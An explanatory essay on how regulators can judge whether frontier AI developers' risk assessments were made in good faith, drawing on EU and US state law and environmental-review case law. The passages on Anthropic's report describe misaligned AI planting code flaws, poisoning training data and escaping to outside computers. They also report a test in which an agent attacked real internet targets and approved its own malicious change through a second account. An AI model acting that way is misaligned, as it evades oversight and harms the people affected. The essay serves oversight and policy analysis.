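# How regulators can tell whether a developer's own risk assessment was done in good faith

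## Developer risk assessments and the legal meaning of good faith

In AI regulation, a risk assessment is a developer's written account of what harm a model could cause, how likely that harm is and whether the risk is acceptable. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, write these assessments about their own products. Regulators in the European Union and California already rely on them, and officials in New York and Illinois will do so under laws that take effect in 2027. Officials often have no direct way to find out whether an assessment's conclusion is right, but they can try to judge whether the developer made an honest attempt to find and report the risks. That is roughly what good faith means here, so a developer can act in good faith and still reach the wrong conclusion.

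### What developers write, and who reads it

A safety framework is a company's standing policy for all its advanced models. In it, the company sets thresholds (the levels of ability or risk at which it says it will act) and describes how it will test for them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines such a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks".

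The risk assessment applies that policy to one model. Staff write threat models, which describe specific routes to harm, including who acts, what steps they take and what access they have. They test how much the model could help someone follow each route, then decide whether it crosses the threshold. A safety case covers similar ground as a structured argument. It makes a main claim, such as "this model is safe enough to sell through an online service", and supports it with smaller claims, which are in turn supported by evidence. Nuclear and railway engineers were writing safety cases long before AI developers were.

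A model report is the document about one model that a developer gives a regulator or publishes. Companies often call a published one a system card. In practice, these documents can overlap. For example, a system card may summarize the risk assessment. Some developers never write a safety case.

A Californian official judging a developer's good faith starts with much less information than an official in Brussels. Developers that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must give the Commission's AI Office their model report without redactions, unless national security law requires some. The public gets a summary, and only where one is necessary. In California, a large developer publishes summaries of its assessments and their results, and about every three months it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a further summary of risks from its internal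 use of its models.

A developer knows more about its model than anyone who reads its risk assessment. It has the model, including versions without safeguards, the logs of every test, and the staff who remember why some tests were abandoned. It also has a strong commercial interest in the result. Under the Code, a signatory that finds a model's risks unacceptable must hold the model back, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary, and then add protections and assess it again. The people who write the assessment are in effect deciding whether their employer may sell its main product. The Code addresses this conflict of interest. One way for a signatory to meet its duty on internal responsibilities is to put risk assessment under an executive who does not also run research or product development. That reduces the conflict, though the executive still works for the company.

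### Four failings that can end in the same sentence

Suppose a developer has trained a model called Heron. The developer's framework sets a threshold for cyberattack. If Heron can break into an ordinary corporate network without expert help, the developer will add safeguards before release. Imagine four reports on Heron that each end with the sentence "Heron does not reach our cyber threshold."

The first report is an honest error. The security team spends five weeks on it, giving Heron every hacking tool it can think of, allowing it hundreds of attempts and paying an outside firm to try as well. Heron falls well short of getting into the network. Three months after release, a hobbyist connects Heron to a kind of debugging software that did not exist during the testing, and it gets in.

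Suppose instead that the team opened the report on the previous model, changed the name, ran one public quiz on computer security overnight and filled in the remaining headings. This is a perfunctory assessment, one that staff complete to satisfy a requirement, with little real inquiry. The team hid nothing, and its conclusion might well be true.

A strategically narrow assessment takes more effort. During an informal trial, an engineer notices that Heron does far better when it can run code. Managers want to keep this finding out of the formal assessment, so they limit its scope to "Heron as a chat assistant", with no ability to run code, even though the sales team has already promised customers a version that can. The testers work rigorously within that scope, and every number they report is accurate.

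The false assessment is the simplest of the four. Heron crossed the threshold in two of five test runs, but the assessment states that it stayed below in all five.

The strategically narrow report may well look the best of the four, since it is long, careful and full of correct figures. The perfunctory one could pass for the sincere work of a firm with three testers and no money for outside help. (The Code lets small and medium-sized signatories give less detail in their model reports, as far as their size and capacity require.) The facts that distinguish the four are mostly missing from the reports: what the engineer saw in the informal trial, when the managers fixed the scope, and how much time the team had.

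The categories also overlap. A company might innocently leave out code execution to save money, then keep it out after the engineer speaks up. The omission has then changed from a shortcut into a strategy, even though the report's wording is the same.

### What EU law requires

Article 55 of the EU's 2024 AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are essentially the most advanced models, whose harms could spread widely enough to affect the EU's market, public health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Article contains little about how to do any of this.

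The detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. Signing the Code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a provider may show compliance with the Act in other ways. According to its timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information or access to a model.

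A signatory works through a fixed sequence before it puts a model on the market:

1. It identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattack; and large-scale manipulation of people. The signatory must also search for others, and write scenarios showing how each could come about.
2. It analyses each risk. This means gathering background information, testing the model, modelling the path to harm, and estimating how probable and how severe the harm would be.
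3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, using tiers that it has defined in measurable terms. At least one tier for each risk must be one that the model has not reached. The signatory must add a safety margin to allow for, among other things, under-elicitation, which is testing so weak that a model looks less capable than it is.
4. If the risks are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and goes back to the first step.

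The model report contains the results, a detailed justification for accepting the risks, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case, even if the developer doesn't call it one.

In many places, the European Commission's Code requires work to be "state of the art", which its glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, *beyond* best practice. Best practice is whatever the providers of such models accept among themselves as the best methods available, so each signatory has to do better than that. A less advanced method is acceptable only where it can conclusively rule out systemic risk. This standard is demanding, and it is awkward to apply because the forefront keeps moving and officials have to know where it is. But it lets a regulator compare the developer's methods with the best in the field,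 without having to ask what the developer privately believed.

Signing and following the Code does not settle the matter either. Its opening objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The AI Office could find that a company carried out every measure on the list and still failed to assess its model's risks as Article 55 requires. This matters a good deal for judging good faith, because a perfunctory assessment typically includes every heading. The Code also asks that all its measures be read in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

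In one place, the Code explicitly makes good faith a condition. A signatory may deliver its model report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay and the AI Office "considers the Signatory to be acting in good faith". The glossary doesn't define the phrase, and the Code gives no test for it. An official must judge the company before the full report arrives, probably from its past behaviour.

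### The three American statutes

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It deals with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make weapons of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control.

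Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten matters, such as setting thresholds and using outside assessors. The law has no equivalent of the European state-of-the-art standard, so a company that wrote a lax framework and followed it would seem to have met this duty, as long as the framework covered all ten matters.

The provision that bears most directly on good faith bars a frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers are also barred from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A California Assembly committee analysis lists this exception among the amendments to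 the bill, so an earlier version apparently banned false statements without it. The first ban covers all frontier developers, but under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only large ones face the civil penalty, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

New York copied both the ban and the exception almost word for word in its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the New York State Senate's online code lists 1 January 2027 as its effective date. The act is slightly stricter than SB 53 about the framework, which must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten matters. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's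 banks and insurers, will receive the summaries on internal use and can make its own rules.

Illinois became the third state to enact such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The state went further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

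The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version Pritzker signed, repeats the ban and its exception word for word. In that text, the auditor checks compliance with the whole section on frameworks and reports, which includes the ban on false statements. On its face, this would require an auditor with access to unredacted material to consider whether the developer's public statements about risk were misleading. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

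The three laws may not all survive. President Trump issued an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported that, as of June 2026, the White House had not indicated that it had sued any state.

### Honesty and reasonableness

Lawyers use "good faith" in two senses. In the subjective sense, people act in good faith if they honestly believe what they say, even if the belief is foolish. In the objective sense, they must also behave as a reasonable person in their position would. The general definition in the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind most American commercial law, combines the two by requiring honesty in fact and the observance of reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing.

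Neither SB 53, the New York act nor the engrossed Illinois bill defines good faith. But the exception requires a statement to be made in good faith *and* to be reasonable, and the second condition would add little if the first already included it. SB 53's whistleblower rules also use two standards. According to the California Legislature's official digest of the bill, an employee may use the company's anonymous internal channel on a belief held "in good faith", while protection for reports to the Attorney General depends on "reasonable cause to believe". The drafters evidently knew the difference between an honest belief and a well-founded one. Good faith in the exception therefore most likely means honesty, with reasonableness as a separate test that the developer must also pass.

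The question of what makes a statement about risk reasonable resembles one the US Supreme Court dealt with in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements of opinion in the documents for a share offering. The justices held that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out wrong. It can still mislead if the speaker omits facts about how it formed the opinion and a reasonable reader would have assumed otherwise. Their example was a company that declares its conduct lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Securities law does not govern SB 53, and a Californian court need not follow the case. But "we believe Heron is below our threshold" is the same kind of statement, and anyone who reads it will assume that somebody tested Heron properly.

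The four invented reports come out differently under the two approaches.

| Report on Heron | Under the EU Code | Under the state bans on false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Adequate if the methods were state of the art. The developer must update the report once the new software undermines it. | The statement was false, but the exception protects it if the testing was reasonable. |
| Perfunctory | Inadequate. One overnight quiz is nowhere near the state of the art. | No violation if the statement happens to be true and does not mislead. If it is false, sincerity alone will not save it. |
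| Strategically narrow | Inadequate. The assessment should include software that the developer can foresee customers connecting to the model. | Depends on whether the omission made an accurate report misleading. |
| False | Inadequate. The developer must report all relevant test results. | A violation, with no good faith to plead. |

The contrast is clearest for the strategically narrow report. A European official only has to point out that the assessment left out code execution, because the company's reasons make no difference. An American attorney general has to argue that the document was misleading even though it contained no false numbers. If that argument succeeds, the company can still respond that it chose the scope honestly and on sensible grounds, and the case then depends mainly on what the managers knew about the engineer's trial.

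Article 55 and the Code test whether the work was adequate, except in the one provision on late reports. The three state bans also test the author's state of mind, but only after someone has shown that a statement was false or misleading. Compliance with the separate American duties to publish a framework and follow it depends only on whether the developer did what it had promised, regardless of its state of mind.

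Where state of mind does matter, a regulator almost always has to infer it from conduct, because people rarely write down that they intend to mislead. A company also has no single mind to examine, and the engineer who watched Heron run code may never have met the person who signed the report. The texts of the bans give no guidance on whose knowledge counts or who has to prove good faith.

The remaining evidence is what people did. An official can ask what the staff tested, what they skipped, when they settled the scope, and what they had already seen by then. Some of this should be on record, because signatories to the European Commission's Code must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and produce them on request, and a developer that redacts a document published under SB 53 must keep the removed text for five years. The reasonableness of a belief is also evidence of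 its sincerity, because the weaker the grounds for it, the harder it is to accept that a team of specialists sincerely held it. This inference has limits, since an exhausted team with a release date four days away can sincerely believe something on very weak grounds.

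## Which threats the assessment covers

A developer can leave a danger out of its risk assessment without writing anything false. The managers in the strategically narrow report on Heron left out code execution in this way. Reviewers easily miss such omissions, because a reader who starts from the report's own table of contents will check the quality of the chapters it lists and may not notice that one is missing.

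A reviewer can avoid this problem with about an afternoon's work. Before opening the assessment, the reviewer writes and dates a list of the threats that a model like this one could pose. The reviewer then reads the developer's version and compares the two. Useful sources for the list include the law, records of past incidents, rival developers' policies and the company's own sales pages, which show what tools customers will connect to the model.

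### The risks that the EU Code names

A European official can draw up a list of risks by following the steps that the European Commission's Code prescribes for signatories. A signatory starts from five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, loss of privacy, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. The signatory looks for possible risks in general research, in what it knows about its own and similar models, in serious incidents and near misses, and in whatever the AI Office and its scientific panel have told developers.

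It then examines the nature and sources of each candidate risk. A risk is systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, would significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale. The checklist of sources, which is explicitly incomplete, covers 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies (such as colluding with other AI models) and 13 features of the model's setting, such as its access to tools or the number of people using it.

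The four compulsory risks go on every signatory's list, whatever this search turns up:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.* The model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier for malicious people to obtain.
- *Loss of control.* People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence.* The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
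- *Harmful manipulation.* The model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

A signatory may conclude that its model is harmless in one of these respects, but it has to analyse the risk to reach that conclusion.

Beyond the four, much depends on the signatory's judgement. Under one of the Code's recitals, signatories should interpret the appendix containing these lists in good faith wherever there is doubt, taking into account the probability and severity of the harm. A company that read "critical systems" to mean only nuclear power stations would struggle to reconcile that reading with the recital.

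### A grid with 24 cells

The names of the risks are too broad for a comparison. "Cyber offence" could mean an attack by a teenager, an attack by a ransomware gang, or a model breaking into a server without being asked to, and a test of one reveals little about the others. A model also poses different dangers when only the developer's staff can use it than when it is on public sale. The Code covers both stages, because its glossary defines "use" as use by the signatory or anyone else.

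So the reviewer can draw up a table that combines each risk with each actor and each stage. Suppose Heron's developer has now produced a full risk assessment. With four risks, three actors and two stages, the table has 24 cells, and the developer has assessed seven of them.

| Risk | Unskilled outsider, internal use | Unskilled outsider, after release | Organised group, internal use | Organised group, after release | Heron itself, internal use | Heron itself, after release |
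|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | No access | **Assessed** | See audit | **Assessed** | Nothing | Nothing |
| Loss of control | No access | Nothing | See audit | Nothing | **Assessed** | **Assessed** |
| Cyber offence | No access | **Assessed** | See audit | Nothing | Nothing | **Assessed** |
| Harmful manipulation | No access | **Assessed** | See audit | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

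In the four "no access" cells, the developer's reason is that members of the public cannot reach Heron before its release. This is a decent reason because it is specific and an official can check it, but it could be wrong. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, says that in April 2026 contractors at firms that label data for the AI company Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. The key gave access to models including the restricted Mythos Preview for about two weeks. A reviewer of Heron should therefore ask who besides employees has a login.

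In the four "see audit" cells, the developer refers to a separate security audit for the risk that a gang or a foreign state steals Heron. This is fine as long as someone reads the audit. If the audit covers only ordinary criminals, those cells still lack an assessment of theft by a foreign state.

That leaves nine cells with no explanation. The two under cyber offence deserve the most attention because of the threats they represent.

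Tests with unskilled users can't show what a professional gang could do with Heron after release. During internal use, the developer presumably runs Heron on the same servers that hold the company's code, where a break-in by the model would do the most damage.

Seven out of 24 can't be read as a score, because the total depends on how the reviewer divides the categories. If the reviewer split "organised group" into gangs and states, the grid would have 32 cells and the same assessment would look worse. A developer that assessed seven cells and gave sound reasons for skipping the other 17 would have done better than one that assessed all 24 superficially.

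The quality of a developer's reason for leaving out a threat depends largely on whether evidence could show it to be false. "We consider this risk remote" is almost impossible to disprove, but "Heron cannot run code, and we sell no version that can" would be disproved if someone found that the sales team had promised such a version. Regulators can also check whether the developer applies its reasons consistently. If it skipped manipulation because it is hard to measure, but assessed loss of control, which is also hard to measure, then difficulty was probably not the real reason. Regulators can also compare the assessment with the company's conduct. A firm that calls cyber risk minor in its assessment while holding back a product because of that risk would need to explain the contradiction.

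### Cyber risk in Anthropic's August 2026 report

A reviewer can try this on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety framework, sets thresholds for four threats. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: known weapons that people with basic technical training might make with AI's help, and novel ones that would otherwise need a world-leading specialist. The third is misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developer did not intend) sabotaging important work, and the fourth is AI that automates research and development. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of the company's models as a whole, applies this policy.

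The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* points out that Anthropic's report has no separate chapter, risk rating or threshold for people who use Claude for hacking.

Of the threats in the grid, the August report is strongest on those where the model itself is the actor. Its misalignment chapter runs to more than 60 pages and covers internal use, external use and the possibility that someone deliberately trained the model to misbehave. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises the chapter's eight routes to catastrophe, which include planting flaws in code to help future models, poisoning their training data, escaping to outside computers and undermining decisions in major governments. A single chapter on chemical and biological weapons covers both small groups and well-resourced teams.

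Like hacking, nuclear and radiological weapons have no threshold, and neither does mass manipulation by human users. The comparison favours Anthropic on one point, because its automation chapter covers the risk that rapid research could upset the balance of power between countries. A reviewer working only from the Code's four headings might not have thought of that risk.

#### Anthropic's reasons

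Anthropic explained in an appendix to the previous edition, its February *Risk Report* (2026), why it keeps the list short. The company believes that paying close attention to a few threats produces better safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin" over many. It gives priority to threats that are likely, could do great damage, are clearly made more dangerous by AI, and still look serious when compared with history. Attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past rank lower, unless the company has a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. Threats that give little early warning rank higher.

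Anthropic's threat intelligence team studies cyberattacks, according to the same appendix, but this work falls outside the system of thresholds. The company defines "catastrophic" harms as the most severe ones, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A hack that shut down a few hospitals would be terrible but would not meet that definition.

The February criteria give Anthropic a respectable case on cyberattacks, which happen so often that defenders get plenty of warning, and none so far has killed anywhere near as many people as a pandemic. Anthropic also says that the policy "is not designed to be comprehensive" and that it will meet further regulatory requirements in separate documents. An official in Brussels therefore can't infer from this public report that Anthropic has broken the Code, and needs the model report to judge. The same applies in California,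 where SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe and counts certain cyberattacks by unsupervised models.

#### The critics' reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the exclusion of cyberattacks odd. He understands the argument to be that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, and replies that Anthropic still has to deal with them in practice.

The August report contains good evidence for that reply. The security blogger found that cyber risk prompted more of the report's changes than any other subject, including changes to monitoring, data retention and the rating for misalignment. That rating rose from "very low" to "low", mainly because of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In ten runs, a model took action against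 real targets on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used a second account to approve its own change.

Anthropic reasonably counted this under misalignment, because the model was acting by itself. In the grid, the finding belongs in the cyber row under "the model itself", but it is also relevant to the neighbouring cells. A model that can attempt this unprompted can presumably attempt it for a paying criminal, and the August report has no rating for that risk.

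Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic itself concluded that the model was a meaningful leap in offensive hacking ability, and it withheld general release until it had built stronger safeguards. This looks very much like the "specific reason" that the February criteria call for. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), which describes misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, adds that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources.

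The omission therefore looks poorly justified, but it is weak evidence of bad faith. A company trying to hide its cyber risk is unlikely to have published the incidents and held back the product. More likely, Anthropic set its categories when models were worse at hacking and has been slow to revise them. A regulator should ask for the missing rating and treat a refusal as more serious than the omission.

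#### Threats inside the chapters

A developer can also narrow a threat's definition while keeping the threat in its report. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported Anthropic's finding that its models may give such groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Mowshowitz thinks substitution is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. Anthropic disclosed the change in a section of the August report, but a reviewer who compared only the chapter titles from February and August would have seen two weapons chapters become one and missed the new wording. It therefore helps to keep old grids together with their definitions.

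Anthropic's report lists eight routes to misalignment and argues that little risk lies outside them. The LessWrong post found this argument unsatisfying, since it amounts to saying that the staff thought hard and came up with these routes. Mowshowitz objects that if a developer builds defences against eight listed dangers and then judges itself on those same eight, it learns little about a ninth. The eight would be a fair sample of the unknown dangers only if nobody had prepared for them specifically. Mowshowitz also objects that the chapter excludes honest mistakes by a model, which can do great damage.

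A reviewer who lists threats before reading the developer's assessment can check how many of them the developer anticipated. This gives a rough idea of how thorough the developer's search was, but it can't show whether the assessment covers every threat, because the reviewer's list has limits too.

Outside reviews also have their own scope. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined only that chapter for the evaluator METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. An official who reads that "METR reviewed the August report" should not assume that the review covered weapons, which are in a separate chapter, or cyber threats, which the report has no chapter on.

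### Where OpenAI and Google draw the boundary

Short lists of threats can differ considerably, as the frameworks of the other two leading American developers show. The table compares Anthropic's August report with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. The two frameworks are standing policies, not assessments, so they indicate what each company committed to look for.

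| Threat | Anthropic, August 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Chapter | Threshold | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No chapter | Under research, no threshold | Threshold |
| Cyberattack by users | No chapter | Threshold | Threshold |
| Mass manipulation | No chapter | Left to usage rules and other policies | Threshold |
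| AI that automates AI research | Chapter | Threshold | Threshold |
| Misaligned AI | Longest chapter | Several topics under research | Exploratory approach |

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Critical is the higher of the two levels in the 2025 framework. It calls for safeguards during development, so it also covers the internal-use half of the grid.

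On this evidence, Anthropic is the exception on cyber risk, and OpenAI and Anthropic both leave mass manipulation outside their thresholds. OpenAI tracked persuasion in an earlier version of its framework but dropped it in April 2025, saying it would address the risk through its usage rules and instructions to its models. A regulator can question a company about differences like these. If two of the company's closest rivals assess a threat, they evidently found it serious and possible to assess, so the company needs a reason for leaving it out that doesn't apply to them. The comparison can mislead when every developer overlooks the same threat, which is another reason for the reviewer to have its own list.

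### What happened with environmental impact statements

American environmental law has had this problem for more than half a century. The National Environmental Policy Act, signed in 1970, requires a federal agency to write an environmental impact statement (EIS) before any major decision that would significantly affect the environment. The agency might be planning its own forest road or deciding whether to license a company's pipeline. In the second case, the company often supplies much of the information and pays the consultants.

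An environmental impact statement (EIS) begins with scoping. The agency announces the project and asks the public, state governments, tribes and other agencies what it should study. Until April 2025, regulations from 1978 required the agency to then identify the significant issues. For each issue it dropped, it had to explain briefly why the effect would be insignificant or say where another study covered it. The White House has withdrawn those regulations, and agencies now follow their own procedures.

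The old scoping rule is similar to the test for blank cells in the grid, but it also let outsiders object before the author had settled the scope, which the grid can't do. The Code recognises the value of involving civil society, but it never requires a signatory to show the public a draft list of risks.

#### The "hard look"

When opponents sue over an EIS, judges ask whether the agency took a "hard look" at the consequences, a phrase the Supreme Court adopted in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976). In practice, they check whether the agency gathered the relevant information, dealt with the important effects and explained its choices. An agency that does all this may still approve a destructive project, because the act prohibits uninformed decisions rather than unwise ones, as the Court said in *Robertson v. Methow Valley* (1989).

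This is about as close as American law comes to testing an assessment for good faith without having to establish what the assessor was thinking. The judge looks at the inquiry, and the agency's motives hardly matter. A regulator could treat Heron's report the same way, asking only whether a developer that took the cyber threat seriously would have left out code execution.

#### Purposes that leave one answer

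Every EIS must compare the project with alternatives, so an agency that wants a particular outcome has an incentive to define the project's purpose in a way that only one option can satisfy. The classic case is *Simmons v. US Army Corps of Engineers* (1997). The city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam a creek to create a reservoir for itself and a neighbouring water district, and it needed a permit from the Corps. The Corps defined the project's purpose as supplying both customers from a single source, which excluded the option of separate sources before anyone had studied it.

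The federal appeals court in Chicago rejected the environmental impact statement. The court wrote that an agency could evade the act if it could "contrive a purpose so slender" that no competing alternatives remained. The Corps had never examined whether a single source was necessary.

Other judges have been more lenient. In *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991), the appeals court in Washington let the Federal Aviation Administration study just two options for a cargo hub at Toledo airport in Ohio: approve the expansion or do nothing. The court agreed that an agency may not define its goals unreasonably narrowly, but thought it could give weight to what the applicant wanted. Because Toledo wanted a hub of its own, the agency did not have to consider airports elsewhere.

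"Heron as a chat assistant" is the kind of purpose the Corps used. Before accepting it, a regulator should find out who needs Heron to be only a chat assistant. If customers do, and the developer sells nothing else, the description is accurate. If the phrase appears in the risk assessment but not in the product plans, its main function is to keep code execution out of the assessment. The same test applies to definitions of "catastrophic", because a high enough bar will exclude almost any threat.

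#### Projects in pieces

Developers can also make a project look harmless by assessing its parts separately. The US Forest Service did this when it planned a logging road through a national forest in Idaho. It assessed the road without the logging, even though it had justified the road's cost by the timber that trucks would carry along it. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the appeals court ordered the agency to study the road and the timber sales together.

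The technique was still in use nearly 30 years later. A pipeline company upgraded one line through Pennsylvania and New Jersey in four successive projects, and the federal energy regulator assessed one of them separately from the other three. In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. FERC* (2014), judges found that the four projects were connected and sent the assessment back to the regulator.

Courts often ask whether a piece of a project has "independent utility", meaning that someone would build it even if the rest never happened. The same test works quite well for AI. A developer might assess a model in March, a tool that lets it browse the web in May and a version that works unsupervised in July, and call each a minor change from the one before. No assessment would then cover an unsupervised model that can browse the web. The European Commission's Code makes this hard to do, because it defines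 a model to include all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards. The reviewer still has to notice that the three small reports concern one product.

### Grades for the document and audits of the forecasts

For many years the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) graded other agencies' draft statements. Each draft got a letter code for the project's environmental effects, from "lack of objections" to "environmentally unsatisfactory", and a number for the draft's adequacy. A 1 meant adequate, a 2 meant that the draft lacked some information, and a 3 meant inadequate. The EPA gave a 3 when a draft failed to assess potentially significant effects, or when reviewers knew of reasonable alternatives outside the range that the draft had studied. The agency that wrote the draft was then supposed to revise it and put it out for public comment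 again.

The EPA stopped issuing these ratings on 22 October 2018, though it still sends written comments. The ratings had given the public a quick way to see the agency's judgement of a project's harm separately from its judgement of the EIS, since a harmful project could have an excellent EIS. An AI regulator also needs to judge a model's danger separately from the quality of its risk assessment, because a sincere developer of a dangerous model may write a better assessment than a careless developer of a safe one.

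A grade for the document can't show whether its forecasts came true. A few researchers went back to find out.

Paul Culhane (1987) checked 239 forecasts from 29 American environmental impact statements against what happened. Fewer than a third of the outcomes clearly matched the forecast. Few forecasts were plainly wrong either, partly because so many were too vague to be proved wrong, as a forecast of "some effect on local wildlife" would be.

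Ralf Buckley (1991) carried out a national audit in Australia, but only about 3% of perhaps a thousand statements had monitoring data good enough to test their predictions. The important numerical predictions that Buckley could test had an average accuracy of 44%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Accuracy here is roughly the ratio between the predicted and the actual effect, so a typical forecast was off by a factor of about two. Accuracy averaged 33% where the effects were worse than predicted and 53% where they were as predicted or milder.

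The last comparison fits the suspicion that authors play down bad outcomes but doesn't prove it, because severe effects may be harder to predict. The testable 3% came mostly from large, controversial projects, which could differ from the rest in either direction.

Audits like these also have a limit that matters more for coverage, which is that they check only the predictions in a document against what happened. An effect left out of the document produces no prediction, so it can't lower the accuracy figure. A statement that omitted the worst consequence could still score perfectly. For AI, a good record on past forecasts is welcome, but it is not evidence about the blank cells in the grid.

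### The Supreme Court's case for deference

Courts have lately become much less willing to find gaps in an EIS. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a proposed 88-mile railway connecting the oil fields of Utah's Uinta Basin to the national network. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, had written an EIS of more than 3,600 pages, but the appeals court in Washington found it deficient because the Board had not properly studied the extra drilling at one end of the line and refining at the other. All eight participating Supreme Court justices voted to reverse.

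Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, told judges to give agencies substantial deference. He reasoned that any project has further effects that someone could study, and that agencies are better placed than courts to decide where to stop because courts lack the necessary technical knowledge and judgement. If judges kept finding omissions, he argued, agencies would write ever longer documents to protect themselves, and the delays would stop useful projects from being built. He wrote that the courts had turned a "legislative acorn" into a "judicial oak". The opinion held that the Board need not study oil wells and refineries, which were separate projects outside its authority. The other three justices reached the same result on the narrower ground that the Board could not lawfully have refused the railway because of what others would do with the oil.

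AI risk assessments also have to stop somewhere. A regulator that always asks for one more scenario will never finish, so a developer's reasonable limit on which threats to cover deserves some respect.

The argument from expertise applies less well to AI developers. The Board did not own the railway and stood to gain nothing from it. The coalition of Utah counties that wanted to build the line did stand to gain, and no justice suggested deferring to it. An AI developer that writes its own risk assessment has expert knowledge, as the Board did, but it also has an interest in the outcome, as the coalition did. If anything, the ruling supports deference by American courts to an AI regulator that has found a gap in an assessment, provided the regulator gave a sensible explanation.

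The ruling on separate projects also fits AI poorly, because much of the harm from a model may come through software that other companies build on it. This is why the Code doesn't let signatories ignore that harm.

### Whether full coverage only makes reports longer

Figures support Kavanaugh's complaint about length. The 1978 regulations said that an EIS should normally take fewer than 150 pages. The White House later found that final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, with a median of 447. Congress responded in 2023 by limiting statements to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects, not counting appendices. Few people read 661 pages, and the people who write the statements know it, so they can hide a problem in a long document about as well as by leaving it out.

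A court might throw out a statement for leaving something out, but almost never for including too much, so a lawyer reviewing a draft adds paragraphs and never deletes any. The added paragraphs protect the agency in court whether or not anyone has learned more about the river.

An AI regulator that penalised every blank cell would create the same incentive. A small safety team would have to take time from other work to fill those cells, most likely from testing the worst threats. Anthropic's worry about spreading its effort too thin is reasonable on this point.

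But a report's length depends less on the number of threats it covers than the objection implies. Anthropic's February report was a little over 100 pages and its August report was 186, though both covered the same four threats. The extra pages added depth, much of it useful. Mowshowitz grumbled about having to read it all but was grateful for how much new information it contained. Similarly, the Uinta Basin statement was 3,600 pages long and still left out the effects that the opponents cared about most.

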